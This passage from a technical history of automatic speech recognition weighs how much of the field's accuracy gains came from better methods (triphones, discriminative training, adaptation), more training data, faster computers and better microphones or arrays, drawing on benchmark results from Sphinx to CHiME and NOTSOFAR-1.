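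The next largest gain came from modelling each sound in its context. The "t" in "two" differs from the one in "true", so triphone modelling uses a separate HMM for each combination of a sound and its two neighbours. With 40 sounds there are 64,000 combinations. Only 7,057 occur in the Resource Management vocabulary, including those that span two words, but that was still too many to train well. Lee and colleagues used a program to merge the most similar models of the same sound until 1,000 were left. Triphones within words halved the error rate when the system used the grammar and cut it by a third when it did not. Makhoul and Schwartz report a similar reduction, by a factor of about two, from BBN's work.

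Some of the improvement came from knowledge of speech rather than general-purpose learning. Lee and colleagues gave each sound its own model in 42 short words that people pronounce carelessly, such as "the" and "of". They did the same for 12 phrases, such as "that are", and adjusted the pronunciations using phonological rules. They credited their results to ample training data, a powerful learning method and detailed models guided by knowledge of speech.

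From the first row to the last, error fell by a factor of 11 with the grammar and 4 without it. The recordings were the same throughout, so better microphones contributed nothing. More training speech probably didn't contribute either. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *CMU SPHINX Tests (Prior to May 1988)* describes the training set for Lee's earlier dissertation as 40 sentences from each of 105 speakers, or 4,200 in total, and the 1989 system used the same number. Nearly all of the difference must therefore come from changes to the method and any extra computing they required.

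The table slightly overstates the improvement. The team tested each version on the same sentences, which favours changes that suit those sentences. On two fresh tests, the final system's error with the grammar was 4.3% and 6.1%, rather than 3.8%. Small differences between versions are also unreliable. The test contained about 1,300 words, at eight or nine per sentence, so the apparent harm from modelling word durations amounts to roughly eight more word errors. The team also added the changes in only one order, and function-word models might have looked less useful if triphones had come first, since both deal with the way neighbouring sounds blend.

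### What more recordings were worth

On Resource Management, error was inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of training speech, so four times as much speech halved the error. Modelling context had the same effect as quadrupling the recordings, and so did adding rates of change. By the same rule, matching the elevenfold gain in the Sphinx table with more recordings alone would have taken about 120 times as much speech, or half a million sentences instead of 4,200.

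That last figure is not a realistic forecast, because the simple version of Sphinx would almost certainly have stopped improving long before that point. Lee and colleagues trained systems on 30, 55, 80 and 105 speakers with different numbers of triphone models. The best number of models rose with the amount of speech, because a small collection can't train many models well and a system with few models gains little from extra speech. This is the strongest evidence from the period that better methods made additional data more useful, and that additional data did the same for better methods.

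The square-root rule may also have applied only to this collection. Makhoul and Schwartz point out that its test sentences followed the same patterns as its training sentences. When researchers doubled the training speech for a harder task, recognizing sentences read aloud from the *Wall Street Journal*, error did not fall significantly. They speculated that more complex models might have made better use of the additional speech.

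Training on many speakers also let strangers use the system without first recording training sentences, as Harpy's users had to. For a fixed amount of speech, a system trained on other people made about four times as many errors as one trained on the user alone. It needed about 15 times as much speech to catch up, close to the 16 that the square-root rule would predict. The number of training speakers mattered less than people had assumed. With the total amount of speech held constant, 12 speakers gave basically the same accuracy on new speakers as 84 did. But four speakers whose accents differed from the American training speech, one of them British, had eight times the usual error rate. Adjusting the models with two minutes of speech from each cut that error rate by a factor of five.

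### Who got the credit at the time

In their summary, Makhoul and Schwartz write that errors fell fivefold over a decade, but later they write that this took only five years within the ARPA programme. The faster rate means that errors halved about every two years rather than every four. Other researchers in the mid-1990s also spoke of halving every two years, so people in the programme seem to have believed that errors were falling at the faster rate.

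One account from these years credited four things: shared recordings, better acoustic models, better language models and a faster cycle of experiments. Computers and search algorithms together made the cycle faster, so a researcher could run an experiment overnight, change the system the next morning and try again. Other accounts put the maturing of the HMM first, followed by large speech collections, common standards for testing, and cheaper computing and storage. They called the influence of cheaper computing and storage indirect. Before the common tests, laboratories used their own recordings and were often careless about keeping training and test material apart, so nobody could tell which methods were better.

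None of these lists includes microphones, and none treats computing power as a sufficient explanation. The people who wrote them were directly involved in the research and had some interest in crediting their own ideas. The Sphinx results independently support at least the credit given to acoustic models. Faster experiments plausibly helped too, which matches what happened with Harpy, but nobody measured the benefit.

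The causes of the gain in speed are clearer. Makhoul and Schwartz estimated that new search algorithms had made recognition at least 100 times faster with little or no loss of accuracy, and that workstations had also become about 100 times faster over the decade. Algorithms and hardware therefore contributed about equally to a combined speedup of 10,000 times. By 1993 a single Hewlett-Packard workstation could take dictation in real time with a 20,000-word vocabulary, but real-time systems typically made up to twice as many errors as the best research systems.

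Baker built a company around that trade-off. Dragon Systems set out to produce the best recogniser that could run in real time on current desktop computers, and kept that aim as the computers changed. Huang, Baker and Reddy write that its technology stood out for simplified algorithms that gave better performance for the computing they used, rather than for algorithms with a lower error rate. Dragon NaturallySpeaking took 15 years to develop. Baker was describing his own company, but he did not claim that its algorithms were more accurate. Hardware limited the accuracy of a product like this, so an algorithm that halved the computing needed could be more useful than one that removed a few errors.

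### The 1993 dispute

At a 1993 colloquium of the US National Academy of Sciences, Makhoul and Schwartz called the arrival of accurate real-time recognition on ordinary workstations a "paradigm shift". Stephen Levinson, a speech researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, objected in *Speech Recognition Technology* (1994), a critique in the colloquium's published volume.

Levinson had asked the speakers how their best systems compared with people. They and many of the participants replied that these systems' error rates were at most ten times those of people, that machines that performed like people would closely resemble the existing ones, and that the technology was already commercially viable. Some thought that people would do little better than the best programs on a standard test that used questions about air travel. Levinson doubted this and added that researchers had shaped the test around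 what their machines could do.

Levinson considered the modelling gains incremental. He compared them to the epicycles of ancient astronomy, which predicted planets' positions quite accurately but could not explain what moved them. He thought speech researchers should have started from meaning instead of treating transcription as the whole problem, because a machine that understood the message would then find the right words. Pierce had made a related point in 1969, and Zue, in *From Signals to Symbols to Meaning* (1991), also argued that success would depend on understanding how people communicate. Levinson attributed real-time operation to advances in microelectronics that owed almost nothing to speech research.

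He was at most half right on that last point. If the search algorithms had contributed a factor of 100, the 1993 demonstrations would have run 100 times too slowly without them. The Sphinx table better supports his description of the modelling gains as incremental. Every step kept the same framework, and the largest cut error by less than a factor of three. But the steps together cut error by a factor of 11, so it is less clear why being incremental should count against them.

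He also forecast that improvements would come painfully slowly and that the technology would stay fragile and sell only in special markets for some time. He predicted that human-level recognition would be everywhere in 40 to 50 years, between 2033 and 2043, and expected this to require a scientific revolution.

The near-term forecast was fairly accurate for conversation. In about 1994, systems got around half the words wrong in the Switchboard telephone calls. In about 2002, Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research* put error on conversational telephone speech at 25% to 30%, whereas halving every two years would have brought it down to about 3%. The majority had a better case on commercial use, though mostly for narrow jobs. AT&T was already routing calls by listening for phrases such as "calling card", and companies sold dictation software that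 required users to pause between words.

The majority's prediction about the structure of future systems held for about two decades. In 2014, Huang, Baker and Reddy wrote that neural networks had replaced the GMMs in leading systems but still worked inside an HMM, and that most language models were still n-grams. Many later recognisers have no HMM but still learn to transcribe from examples.

Levinson's long-range date turned out to be cautious. By 2014, ordinary smartphones included speech recognition for free, and within a few years researchers were claiming human-level accuracy on some recordings, although others disputed the claims. The systems behind those claims were trained to transcribe speech, whereas Levinson had thought they would have to start from meaning.

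## 1995 to 2010: slowing progress, and the case that data and computers did the work

Researchers in the mid-1990s believed that errors were halving every two years. On telephone conversations, the error rate fell from around half of all words in 1994 to about 15% ten years later, halving roughly every six years. In this period researchers began to write that computers and larger speech collections explained most of the recent gains. The people usually cited for this view thought progress was slowing and wanted new methods.

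### The NIST tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the common tests for ARPA, by then renamed DARPA, and kept adding harder tasks. *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark*, a version of its progress chart, groups the tasks into read, spontaneous, conversational and broadcast speech. The read speech tasks started with the Resource Management questions about ships and moved on to newspaper text, with vocabularies of 5,000 and then 20,000 words. The air travel questions that Levinson had criticised were the spontaneous task. Other tests varied the microphone, added noise or used foreign languages.

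NIST added broadcast news to its tests in 1996, after a pilot test on a radio business programme gave a lowest error rate of 27%. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports a lowest error rate of 13.5%, down from 16.2% a year earlier. The two tests used different broadcasts, so easier recordings may explain some of the fall. The 1998 results also give a rough idea of how much computing power affected accuracy. NIST ran a separate contest for systems that took less than ten times the length of the broadcast to process it, and the best of those had an error rate of 16.1%. If the strongest laboratories entered both contests, limiting computing time raised the error rate by about as much as the field had lowered it in a year.

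Conversation was much harder to recognize. In the early 1990s, Texas Instruments had collected Switchboard, using an automated operator that connected strangers by telephone and gave them a topic to discuss. It holds about 2,400 calls from some 540 speakers, who interrupt each other, restart sentences and swallow words. Laboratories trained on Switchboard calls, and NIST drew test calls from the same project. As a result, most of the speakers in the Switchboard part of NIST's 2000 test also appear in the training recordings, so a system can do well on it partly by having learned their voices.

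The error rate on calls like these was still around 40% in 1997 (when people got about 4% of the words wrong) and 25% to 30% in about 2002. Wegmann and Gillick (2010), in *Why has (reasonably accurate) Automatic Speech Recognition been so hard to achieve?*, put the rate at around 15%, citing IBM's 2006 account of its work for DARPA. These rounded figures come from different sets of calls, but differences between the calls probably can't explain so large an overall fall.

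NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation*, a list of its tests from 2002 to 2009, last includes telephone conversations in October 2004. The later tests covered meetings instead, so they do not show whether recognition of telephone conversations improved in the second half of the 2000s.

### Where the common explanation came from

Scharenborg called it generally acknowledged that computing power and more speech data explained much of the recent gain, and cited two works as examples. One was *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, by Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan (1996), which followed a conference paper of the same title. In the conference paper, Bourlard (1995) argued that the field's habit of pursuing whatever lowered the error rate was suppressing new ideas. Laboratories had tuned the leading approach for years, until it reached a local minimum in error, where any small change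 made it worse even if a quite different design could do better. New ideas had not been tuned this way, so they nearly always raised the error rate at first. Bourlard gave examples of work that had initially raised the error rate but later succeeded, including one in which error rose to 130%.

This could explain why a field would come to rely on data and computers, since both improve an existing design without making it worse first. But Bourlard presented this claim about incentives as his own belief, and it could be true however much of the gains came from data or computers.

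All three 1996 authors later contributed to *Pushing the Envelope—Aside* (Morgan, Zhu and colleagues, 2005). The paper describes the core acoustic step, turning sound into short-time spectra, as essentially unchanged for decades. That is fair, but most of the eleven-fold gain in Sphinx came from how the system processed the spectra afterwards.

The other work Scharenborg cites, Moore and Cutler's *Constraints on Theories of Human vs. Machine Recognition of Speech* (2001), credits the growth of the technology to both the introduction of hidden Markov models in the 1980s and "the relentless increase in desktop computing power". The first is an algorithm, so the paper supports only half of the common explanation, and it doesn't measure how much either contributed.

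Moore and Cutler do offer a graph of error against training data, which Roger Moore, a British speech researcher, had published shortly before. He returned to the subject in a 2003 paper, which Scharenborg also relied on. All the measurements came from Lori Lamel and colleagues in France, who had trained broadcast news recognisers on different amounts of speech. The supposed consensus therefore rested on informed opinion and one group's results. Those results also concern what more data would do for a system from 2000, not what it had done since 1980.

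### Moore's straight line

Lamel's group used a recogniser to transcribe broadcasts, then trained new systems on these imperfect transcripts. In a second version of the experiment, they used closed captions to filter the transcripts. Moore (2003) reproduces the results in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*.

| Hours, unfiltered | Hours, filtered | WER, unfiltered | WER, filtered |
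|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 26.4% | 25.7% |
| 17 | 13 | 25.2% | 23.7% |
| 28 | 21 | 24.3% | 22.5% |
| 76 | 57 | 22.4% | 21.1% |
| 140 | 108 | 21.0% | 19.9% |

Moore noticed that error falls in a nearly straight line when the hours are on a logarithmic scale, so that each tenfold increase removes the same number of percentage points. Fitting a line to the unfiltered results gives

$$\text{WER} = 30.5 - 4.34 \log_{10} h$$

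where $h$ is the number of hours and WER is in per cent. Ten times as much speech is worth a little over four points. The line predicts an error of 13% at 10,000 hours and reaches zero at about 10 million. The filtered line reaches zero at about 3 million. From a later set of experiments by the same group, Moore got 600,000 to 800,000 hours.

He compared these totals with rough estimates of how much speech a person hears. A two-year-old has heard about 1,000 hours, a ten-year-old 10,000 and an eighty-year-old 150,000. By these estimates, a machine would need 4 to 70 human lifetimes of speech to make no errors, whereas a child recognises speech well by age ten. The adult figure assumes two hours of conversation and 3.7 hours of radio or television a day. It could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of two, but that would hardly affect the comparison. Children also learn without transcripts,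 though they can see what people are talking about.

Extending the fitted line to zero error is the weak step. The line can't hold indefinitely, since beyond 10 million hours it predicts negative error, and other curves fit the same results. If each tenfold increase in speech removed 17% of the remaining errors instead of a fixed number of percentage points, the curve would still pass within half a percentage point of every unfiltered result, but it would predict an error of about 9% at 10 million hours. Later researchers found curves of this second kind over much wider ranges. Zero is also the wrong target, because people make errors too. Moore's line reaches 4%, the human figure for Switchboard, with about one-eighth of the speech it requires to reach zero.

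The later experiments give a better test of whether the line is straight because one series covers a 600-fold range, from 12 minutes to 123 hours of carefully transcribed speech. The last column below shows the improvement, in points, per tenfold increase in transcribed speech from one row to the next.

| Hours | WER | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 53.1% | |
| 1 | 33.3% | 28 |
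| 33 | 20.7% | 8 |
| 67 | 19.1% | 5 |
| 123 | 18.0% | 4 |

The curve flattens, although Moore called it near linear. A straight line through all five points reaches zero at about 2,700 hours. A line through the last three reaches zero at about 750,000 hours, which is within Moore's range and suggests that he extended the flatter end. A line through the last two gives about 2.6 million hours. The estimate therefore varies by a factor of almost a thousand depending on which points are used.

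Moore's practical conclusion doesn't depend on these totals. Each additional hour was helping less, and a laboratory that already had 100 hours would need about 1,000 to lower the error rate by another four points. The first version of his argument, *There's No Data Like More Data* (Moore, 2001), suggested that the field might be wasting its data and called for methods that would reduce errors more for the same increase in data. It is odd to cite the paper as evidence that algorithms matter little, since it argues that the field would stop improving without better ones.

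The tables also show that hours are a crude measure of data. At each step, the filtered systems made fewer errors than the unfiltered ones, with about three quarters as much speech. A system with 21 hours of filtered speech did about as well as one with 76 hours of unfiltered speech.

Text mattered even more. In one of the later experiments, the group trained the language model on 1.8 million words instead of more than a billion. With the smaller text collection and 135 hours of automatically transcribed speech, the error rate was 37.4%. With the larger collection and only 4 hours of speech, it was 37.3%. The additional text therefore reduced error about as much as a 34-fold increase in audio. This result is the strongest support in Moore's paper for crediting data.

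### Gains on the same recordings

If data and computers explained nearly everything, changing the method while keeping the same recordings should have gained little. Discriminative training is one change that researchers can test in this way. Ordinary HMM training, called maximum likelihood, adjusts the model to make each recording as probable as possible given its correct transcript. It pays no attention to whether a wrong transcript becomes probable too. Maximum mutual information (MMI) training, the best-known discriminative method, maximises

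$$F = \sum_r \log \frac{P(X_r \mid W_r)\,P(W_r)}{\sum_{W} P(X_r \mid W)\,P(W)}$$

where $X_r$ is a training recording, $W_r$ is its correct transcript, and the sum in the denominator runs over all possible transcripts.

In the earlier example, the probability of the recording was 0.099 given "see" and 0.048 given "fee". If the two words are equally likely beforehand, "see" has 67% of the total. Suppose that a change to the model lowers the two probabilities to 0.090 and 0.020. The change makes the model worse by the maximum likelihood criterion, because the recording is now less probable given the correct word, "see", but better by the MMI criterion, because the share of "see" rises to 82%.

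A long sentence has too many possible wrong transcripts to add up, so the practical method is to run a recogniser over the training speech and store its most plausible guesses in a compact network called a lattice. MMI was more than twenty years old by 2010, but Wegmann (2010), in *Approximations to the MMI criterion and their effect on lattice-based MMI*, writes that early versions worked well only on small tasks such as recognising digits. After Phil Woodland and Daniel Povey refined the method, laboratories could expect a gain of 10% to 20%, whatever the size of the task or the model. Corrective training, an earlier discriminative method, had removed 16% to 18% of the errors in Sphinx.

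If that gain is a relative reduction in error, Moore's line gives an estimate of how much extra data would have had the same effect. For a system with an error rate of 20%, removing 10% to 20% of the errors lowers the rate by 2 to 4 percentage points. A laboratory would otherwise need three to eight times as much speech to achieve this, according to Moore's line. The estimate is rough because the two figures come from different systems and tasks. Discriminative training also takes a lot of computing, because the machine has to recognise its whole training set before it can learn from its mistakes.

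Wegmann and Gillick made a cleaner comparison by training models on the same 66 hours of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal* and testing them on about an hour of similar speech. A deliberately simple HMM had an error rate of 18%. MMI training cut this to 12%, as did keeping ordinary training but describing each state with ten bell curves instead of one. Larger and more sophisticated models, with features such as triphones that span two words, brought the error rate below 6%. Better modelling thus cut errors by a factor of three with no additional speech, although the larger models needed more computing power. This doesn't measure progress after 1995, because the starting model was simpler than those good laboratories used at the time.

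Speaker adaptation uses a little extra speech very efficiently. A large recogniser has thousands of bell curves, and a minute or two of a new user's speech is far too little to re-estimate each one. A common solution is to move many of their centres together:

$$\hat{\mu} = A\mu + b$$

The system estimates the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ from the user's speech and applies them even to sounds the user has not yet made. The fivefold reduction in errors for unfamiliar accents in the earlier ARPA work was an extreme case, because adaptation helps less when the system already suits the speaker.

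Laboratories could also combine finished systems. A program called ROVER lines up the transcripts from several recognisers and takes a vote on each word. If three recognisers each got 20% of words wrong, independently, at least two would be wrong on only 10.4% of words, so voting would remove nearly half the errors. Real recognisers make many of the same mistakes, so the actual benefit is smaller. The NIST (2000) results for telephone conversations include a ROVER combination that used systems from AT&T and BBN. The combination required running every system but no new recordings.

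### Shuffled speech

Wegmann and Gillick, who worked at the speech company Nuance, wanted to know why HMMs still made so many errors. They suspected the assumption that frames are independent once the states are known, which everyone in the field knew to be false. Suppose a speaker holds a vowel for ten frames, and each frame fits the wrong word 1.3 times as well as the right one. The model multiplies these ratios, which gives the wrong word an advantage of about 14 to 1. But the frames are nearly copies of one another, so together they provide little more evidence than one frame would.

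Engineers' unofficial remedy for this overconfidence was to give the language model extra weight. Wegmann and Gillick had routinely multiplied its score by 16. When they generated artificial speech from the HMM, so that its assumptions were true, the best multiplier was 1 and the error rate was 0.2%, compared with 18% on real speech.

Artificial speech might be easy to recognise for other reasons, so they also rearranged real speech. They matched every frame of the test recordings to an HMM state, which lasted 3.4 frames on average, and pooled the frames for each state. They then rebuilt each sentence by replacing every frame with one drawn at random from the same state's pool. This kept the words, states and timing, but the frames no longer depended on their neighbours. In other versions they kept some of the real frames or repeated a single frame throughout each state.

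| Frames in each state | WER |
|---|---|
| All real | 17.7% |
| First real frame, repeated | 23.8% |
| All random | 0.6% |
| One random frame, repeated | 4.4% |
| First frame real, others random | 5.7% |

Using all the real frames instead of repeating the first one removed only 26% of errors, compared with 86% for random frames. The later real frames in a state therefore add little new evidence, although the model gives each one full weight. Restoring just the first real frame of each state raised error from 0.6% to 5.7%, so the dependence between frames also extends from one state to the next.

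They also tested the false assumption that the measurements in each state follow a simple bell curve. The rearranged frames fit such a curve as poorly as the originals did, yet error was still under 1%, so the shape of the curves could not be the main problem.

The 0.6% error rate doesn't show how accurate a better model would be on real speech. The experiment used read speech and simple models, and it drew its random frames from all 18 test speakers. When Wegmann and Gillick drew only on frames from the same speaker, error was 2.0%, although the pools were then so small that some of the dependence between frames remained. More importantly, shuffling makes the recordings more informative. If a speaker pronounces one vowel oddly, every frame of it is odd, whereas frames from other sentences and speakers average the oddness out. A better model could learn not to count the same evidence repeatedly,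 but it could not recover evidence that the recording lacks.

The result shows a fault in the HMMs that laboratories were using, not in every possible HMM. In principle, an HMM with enough hidden states could represent the dependence between frames, given enough data and computing power to train it.

Another experiment with artificial speech suggests why discriminative training helped. Wegmann and Gillick deliberately gave some sounds too little weight, which raised the error rate from 0.84% to 32.4%. After 100 rounds of MMI training, it fell to 0.93%. MMI can therefore compensate for badly weighted evidence without correcting the false assumption. Wegmann, Gillick and Gillick (2012), in *Discriminative training for speech recognition is compensating for statistical dependence*, argued that MMI does this in practice.

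If a false assumption in the model causes most of the errors, training the same model on more recordings can't remove them, because it only makes the model's estimates more precise. Wegmann and Gillick attributed the progress of the previous decade mainly to the combination of more speech data and an algorithm, discriminative training, and thought that both might have run their course.

### What people expected in 2010

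Moore had also asked researchers for their forecasts at workshops in 1997 and 2003. *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003* (Moore, 2005) reports that nearly half of attendees replied each time. On average, respondents expected a machine to match an ordinary human transcriber by 2046 in the first survey and by 2039 in the second, while the share who answered "never" rose from 9% to 19%. The 2003 average is misleading because one person answered 3827, and without that answer it would fall before 2020. In 2003, 41% also said that the HMM would never be replaced in most recognisers.

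Attendees of the 1997 meeting agreed not to publish the results at the time, after discussing how funders might react. Researchers in the field may therefore have been more hopeful in public than in private during these years.

In 2009 Janet Baker, a co-founder of Dragon Systems, and several academic and industrial colleagues published a research agenda. Robert Fortner, in the essay *Rest in Peas* (2010), quotes its warning that nobody could "predict and collect separate data for any and all types of speech". He also highlights its proposal for "cognition-derived recognition", which would study how people process language and imitate the relevant abilities. The warning was reasonable, but Baker and her colleagues underestimated how far large, mixed collections could replace separate ones. They also misjudged where the next large gain would come from, although they were proposing research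 rather than predicting results. Within a few years, neural networks had replaced the GMMs inside ordinary HMM systems, and they learned from transcribed speech as before, not from a theory of the brain.

Fortner argued that progress in recognizing conversation had stopped without anyone noticing. In his account, accuracy had levelled off at 80% in 2001, and neither more data nor more computing power had helped since. He credited the earlier gains mainly to faster computers and more digital text, and wrote that the core methods dated from the 1950s and 1960s and had not changed.

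His dates were wrong. He gave 2002 as the last year in which NIST tested conversational speech, but NIST tested it again in 2003 and 2004. He thought progress had stopped at an error rate of 20%, but IBM reported about 15% in 2006. He was also wrong about the methods. The basic theory of HMMs dates from the 1960s, but triphones, mixtures of bell curves, speaker adaptation and large-scale discriminative training all came later, and experiments on fixed recordings show that several of them cut errors substantially.

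Fortner was right that machines were still far worse than people at recognizing conversational speech, and that official testing of this had ended. The trade magazine Speech Technology called his essay poorly informed, and its article *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet* replied that nobody calls aeronautical engineering dead because airliners can't reach the moon. This comparison defends the usefulness of speech recognition but doesn't address whether accuracy had stopped improving.

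Fortner's larger mistake was to treat a slowdown in one family of models as a limit on statistical learning. He concluded that machines would need artificial intelligence before they could recognise conversation. Two months earlier, Wegmann and Gillick had traced most of the errors in their own tests to a much narrower problem, the way HMMs counted evidence from neighbouring frames.

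## What better microphones contributed, from headsets to microphone arrays

Most of the gains described so far were measured in tests that kept the microphone the same, so better microphones could have contributed little to them. In the few tests that deliberately varied the microphone, it affected the results about as much as several years of work on models.

### What the room does to the signal

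A microphone picks up the speaker's voice along with every other sound in the room. Engineers describe the balance with the signal-to-noise ratio, measured in decibels (dB):

$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}$$

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, and at 10 dB it has ten times. The power of a voice falls roughly with the square of the distance, while background noise is often about equally loud everywhere in a room. A headset microphone 5 centimetres from the mouth therefore receives about 400 times as much speech power as a microphone a metre away, an advantage of 26 dB.

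Walls and tables add echoes, which are delayed copies of the voice. If the echoes take half a second to die away, each sound overlaps the next 50 frames, so the spectrum of a consonant also contains the vowel before it. Moving the microphone back weakens the direct voice but hardly affects the echoes. In many ordinary rooms, the echoes are stronger than the direct voice once the microphone is more than about a metre from the speaker.

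A traditional telephone line degrades speech differently, by carrying only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz. Much of the hiss that distinguishes "see" from "fee" lies above that range.

*State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition* groups all these effects, along with differences between microphones, as "channel variability". Software can undo some of them. Suppose that a microphone multiplies the power at each frequency $f$ by a fixed factor $H(f)$. If $X_t(f)$ is the power of the original speech in frame $t$ and $Y_t(f)$ is the power the machine receives, then

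$$\log Y_t(f) = \log X_t(f) + \log H(f)$$

The last term is the same in every frame, so subtracting the average over the whole recording removes it. In *The 1998 HTK System for Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech*, Hain, Niesler and colleagues normalised each side of a call separately, which makes sense because the two callers have different telephones. They also analysed a narrower range of frequencies.

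Subtraction doesn't remove noise, because noise adds power to the signal instead of multiplying it. It also doesn't remove echoes that last for many frames. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) describes a 1994 ARPA test that mixed car noise into newspaper sentences read aloud. At signal-to-noise ratios of 10 dB and 16 dB, machines without noise adaptation got more than 40% of words wrong. One algorithm used a few seconds of noise without speech to adjust the recogniser's models, and its error rate at 10 dB was 12.8%.

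### The 1995 microphone test

ARPA's Hub 3 test of 1995 measured how the type and position of a microphone affect recognition. NIST's *CSR '95 Hub-3 Development Test Data* (1996) describes the equipment used for the practice recordings, which captured speech from eight microphones at once in two places with different background noise. Deshmukh, Duncan and colleagues report in *Benchmarking Human Performance for Continuous Speech Recognition* that, for the final test, people read 300 sentences from news articles into two microphones each. One was always a Sennheiser headset, and the other was a Shure microphone on a boom, a small directional microphone from Audio-Technica, or a Radio Shack model on a desk stand.

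Lippmann reports that the best system, from Cambridge University, had an error rate of 6.6% with the headset and roughly 24% with the Radio Shack microphone, in an office where the signal-to-noise ratio was about 20 dB. Human listeners, voting in groups of three, got less than 1% of words wrong with either microphone.

Changing the microphone therefore multiplied the machine's errors by about 3.6. The Radio Shack model was both cheaper and farther from the mouth, so this doesn't measure how much a better microphone would help at the same distance. Differences between speakers may also account for part of the gap, because only some of them used the Radio Shack model.

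The Cambridge system made this many errors even after adapting to the microphone. *The HTK Large Vocabulary Recognition System for the 1995 ARPA H3 Task* (Woodland, Gales and colleagues, 1996) describes the two stages of this adaptation. The system started with models suited to noisy speech, which the team obtained either by retraining on recordings from several microphones or by combining clean-speech models with estimates of the noise. It then adjusted the models to the speaker and room, using the same kind of linear transformation as speaker adaptation.

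In the same test, Carnegie Mellon's models, trained on clean speech, had an error rate of 14.4% with the headset and 64.8% with the other microphones. Retraining them on speech with artificial noise cut the 64.8% to 32.9%, and correcting each recording for noise and frequency response cut it to 27.5%. These steps removed about three quarters of the extra errors without changing the microphones. The error rate was still almost twice the headset's, however, and information drowned out by noise mostly can't be recovered.

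### Combining several microphones

When a microphone can't be close to the mouth, several distant ones can partly make up for it. The simplest method is delay-and-sum beamforming. Suppose two microphones are 10 centimetres apart and the speaker is in line with both. Sound travels about 343 metres per second, so the voice reaches the second microphone 0.29 milliseconds after the first. At 16,000 samples per second, that is a delay of about five samples.

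The program first estimates this delay, for example by sliding one recording along the other until they match best. It then shifts the recordings into line and averages them:

$$y(t) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} x_m(t + \tau_m)$$

Here $M$ is the number of microphones, $x_m$ is the recording from microphone $m$, and $\tau_m$ is the delay at that microphone. After the shift, the speech is the same in every recording, so averaging leaves it unchanged. If the noise is equally strong at each microphone but unrelated from one microphone to another, averaging partly cancels it and reduces its power to $1/M$ of the original. The SNR therefore rises by $10\log_{10} M$ dB, which is 3 dB for two microphones and about 9 dB for eight.

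A 9 dB gain is equivalent to moving one microphone 2.8 times closer. An array a metre away would need about 400 microphones to match the headset's 26 dB advantage, even in ideal conditions.

Real rooms give less because the noise at different microphones is related. A fan's low hum can have a wavelength of more than a metre, so it is nearly identical across a small array and averaging hardly reduces it. If the noise at every pair of microphones has a correlation of $\rho$ after the shift, the gain becomes

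$$10\log_{10}\frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}$$

With eight microphones and a correlation of 0.5, this gain is only 2.5 dB. Speakers also move, which makes the estimated delays wrong, and some microphones are much worse placed than others. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) reports that most teams in two recent contests had their systems choose the better microphones and ignore the rest.

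Besides averaging away random noise, an array can weaken the voice of a second person talking from another direction. That voice reaches the microphones with different delays, so the shifts that align the wanted voice leave the second one misaligned. More elaborate beamformers give each microphone its own weight at each frequency, to suppress other sources as much as possible while preserving the wanted voice.

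### Meetings and dinner parties

Arrays suit meetings, where few people want to wear a headset. The AMI collection, from 2005, contains 100 hours of meetings and is still a common test. Cornell and colleagues put the best error rates on its recordings from distant microphones at more than about 20% when a system must also work out who said each word.

The CHiME challenges, a series of contests in recognising speech in noisy places, began in 2011. The first two simulated one person speaking in a noisy home, with two microphones placed like a listener's ears. CHiME-3 and CHiME-4 used larger arrays and more kinds of noise, but still had one person reading aloud. CHiME-5 and CHiME-6, in 2018 and 2020, used recordings of real dinner parties with four people.

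The CHiME-6 party recordings remained hard to transcribe even with 24 microphones in six arrays. The best systems of 2023 and 2024 had error rates above 30%, on a strict score that also penalises words assigned to the wrong speaker or time. One of those systems, from the STCON team, had an error rate of 13.8% on office meetings recorded with a single array of seven microphones. The party guests spoke more casually and were spread over several rooms. Error rates on the parties were noticeably lower when the organisers gave the systems a record of who spoke when, so part of the difficulty was keeping track of the speakers.

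The office meetings come from NOTSOFAR-1, part of the 2024 contest, and allow a direct comparison between microphones and software. The organisers recorded 315 meetings in 30 rooms, using both single-channel devices and seven-microphone arrays. The winning team came from the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC). *Summary of the NOTSOFAR-1 Challenge* (Abramovski, Vinnikov and colleagues, 2025) gives these error rates on the same strict score.

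| | Single channel | Seven-microphone array |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline system | 41.4% | 28.3% |
| USTC's winning system | 22.2% | 10.8% |

The array alone removed 13.1 points, the better software alone removed 19.2, and the two together removed 30.6. Averaging over the two possible orders of adding these improvements, as in the Shapley decomposition, attributes about 40% of the reduction to the array and 60% to the software. USTC built on large recognisers that others had already trained, so the software's share includes the data and computing power used to train them. The single-channel recordings came from different devices, which may have been better or worse than one microphone of the array.

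The array helped the better system more, removing 51% of USTC's errors and 32% of the baseline's. Part of this gain came from separating people who talked at once. In meetings with debate-style interruptions, the best array results were about as good as in an average meeting, while single-channel systems did poorly. The array also helped with recognizing words, not just assigning them to speakers. It cut USTC's error rate from 17.7% to 9.5% on a score that ignores who said what.

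USTC also made better use of the array's output by retraining its recogniser on real and simulated speech that had passed through the array processing, which cut its error rate on a practice set from 16.57% to 9.87%. Abramovski and colleagues suspect that USTC won mainly because it improved its recogniser, since other teams reported being better at detecting who spoke when. They caution that teams may have measured their detection accuracy differently.

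The array processing changed much less. Every team in the main CHiME-7 and CHiME-8 contests used guided source separation, as the best CHiME-6 systems had done. This method starts from an estimate of who spoke when, works out which person is loudest at each frequency and moment, and builds a beamformer for each person. When USTC replaced it with a neural network guiding a beamformer, errors rose by 3% to 4% in relative terms. Yet the best CHiME-8 systems beat the previous year's best CHiME-7 systems on the three sets of recordings that both contests used. Because the recordings were the same, newer microphones can't explain that improvement.

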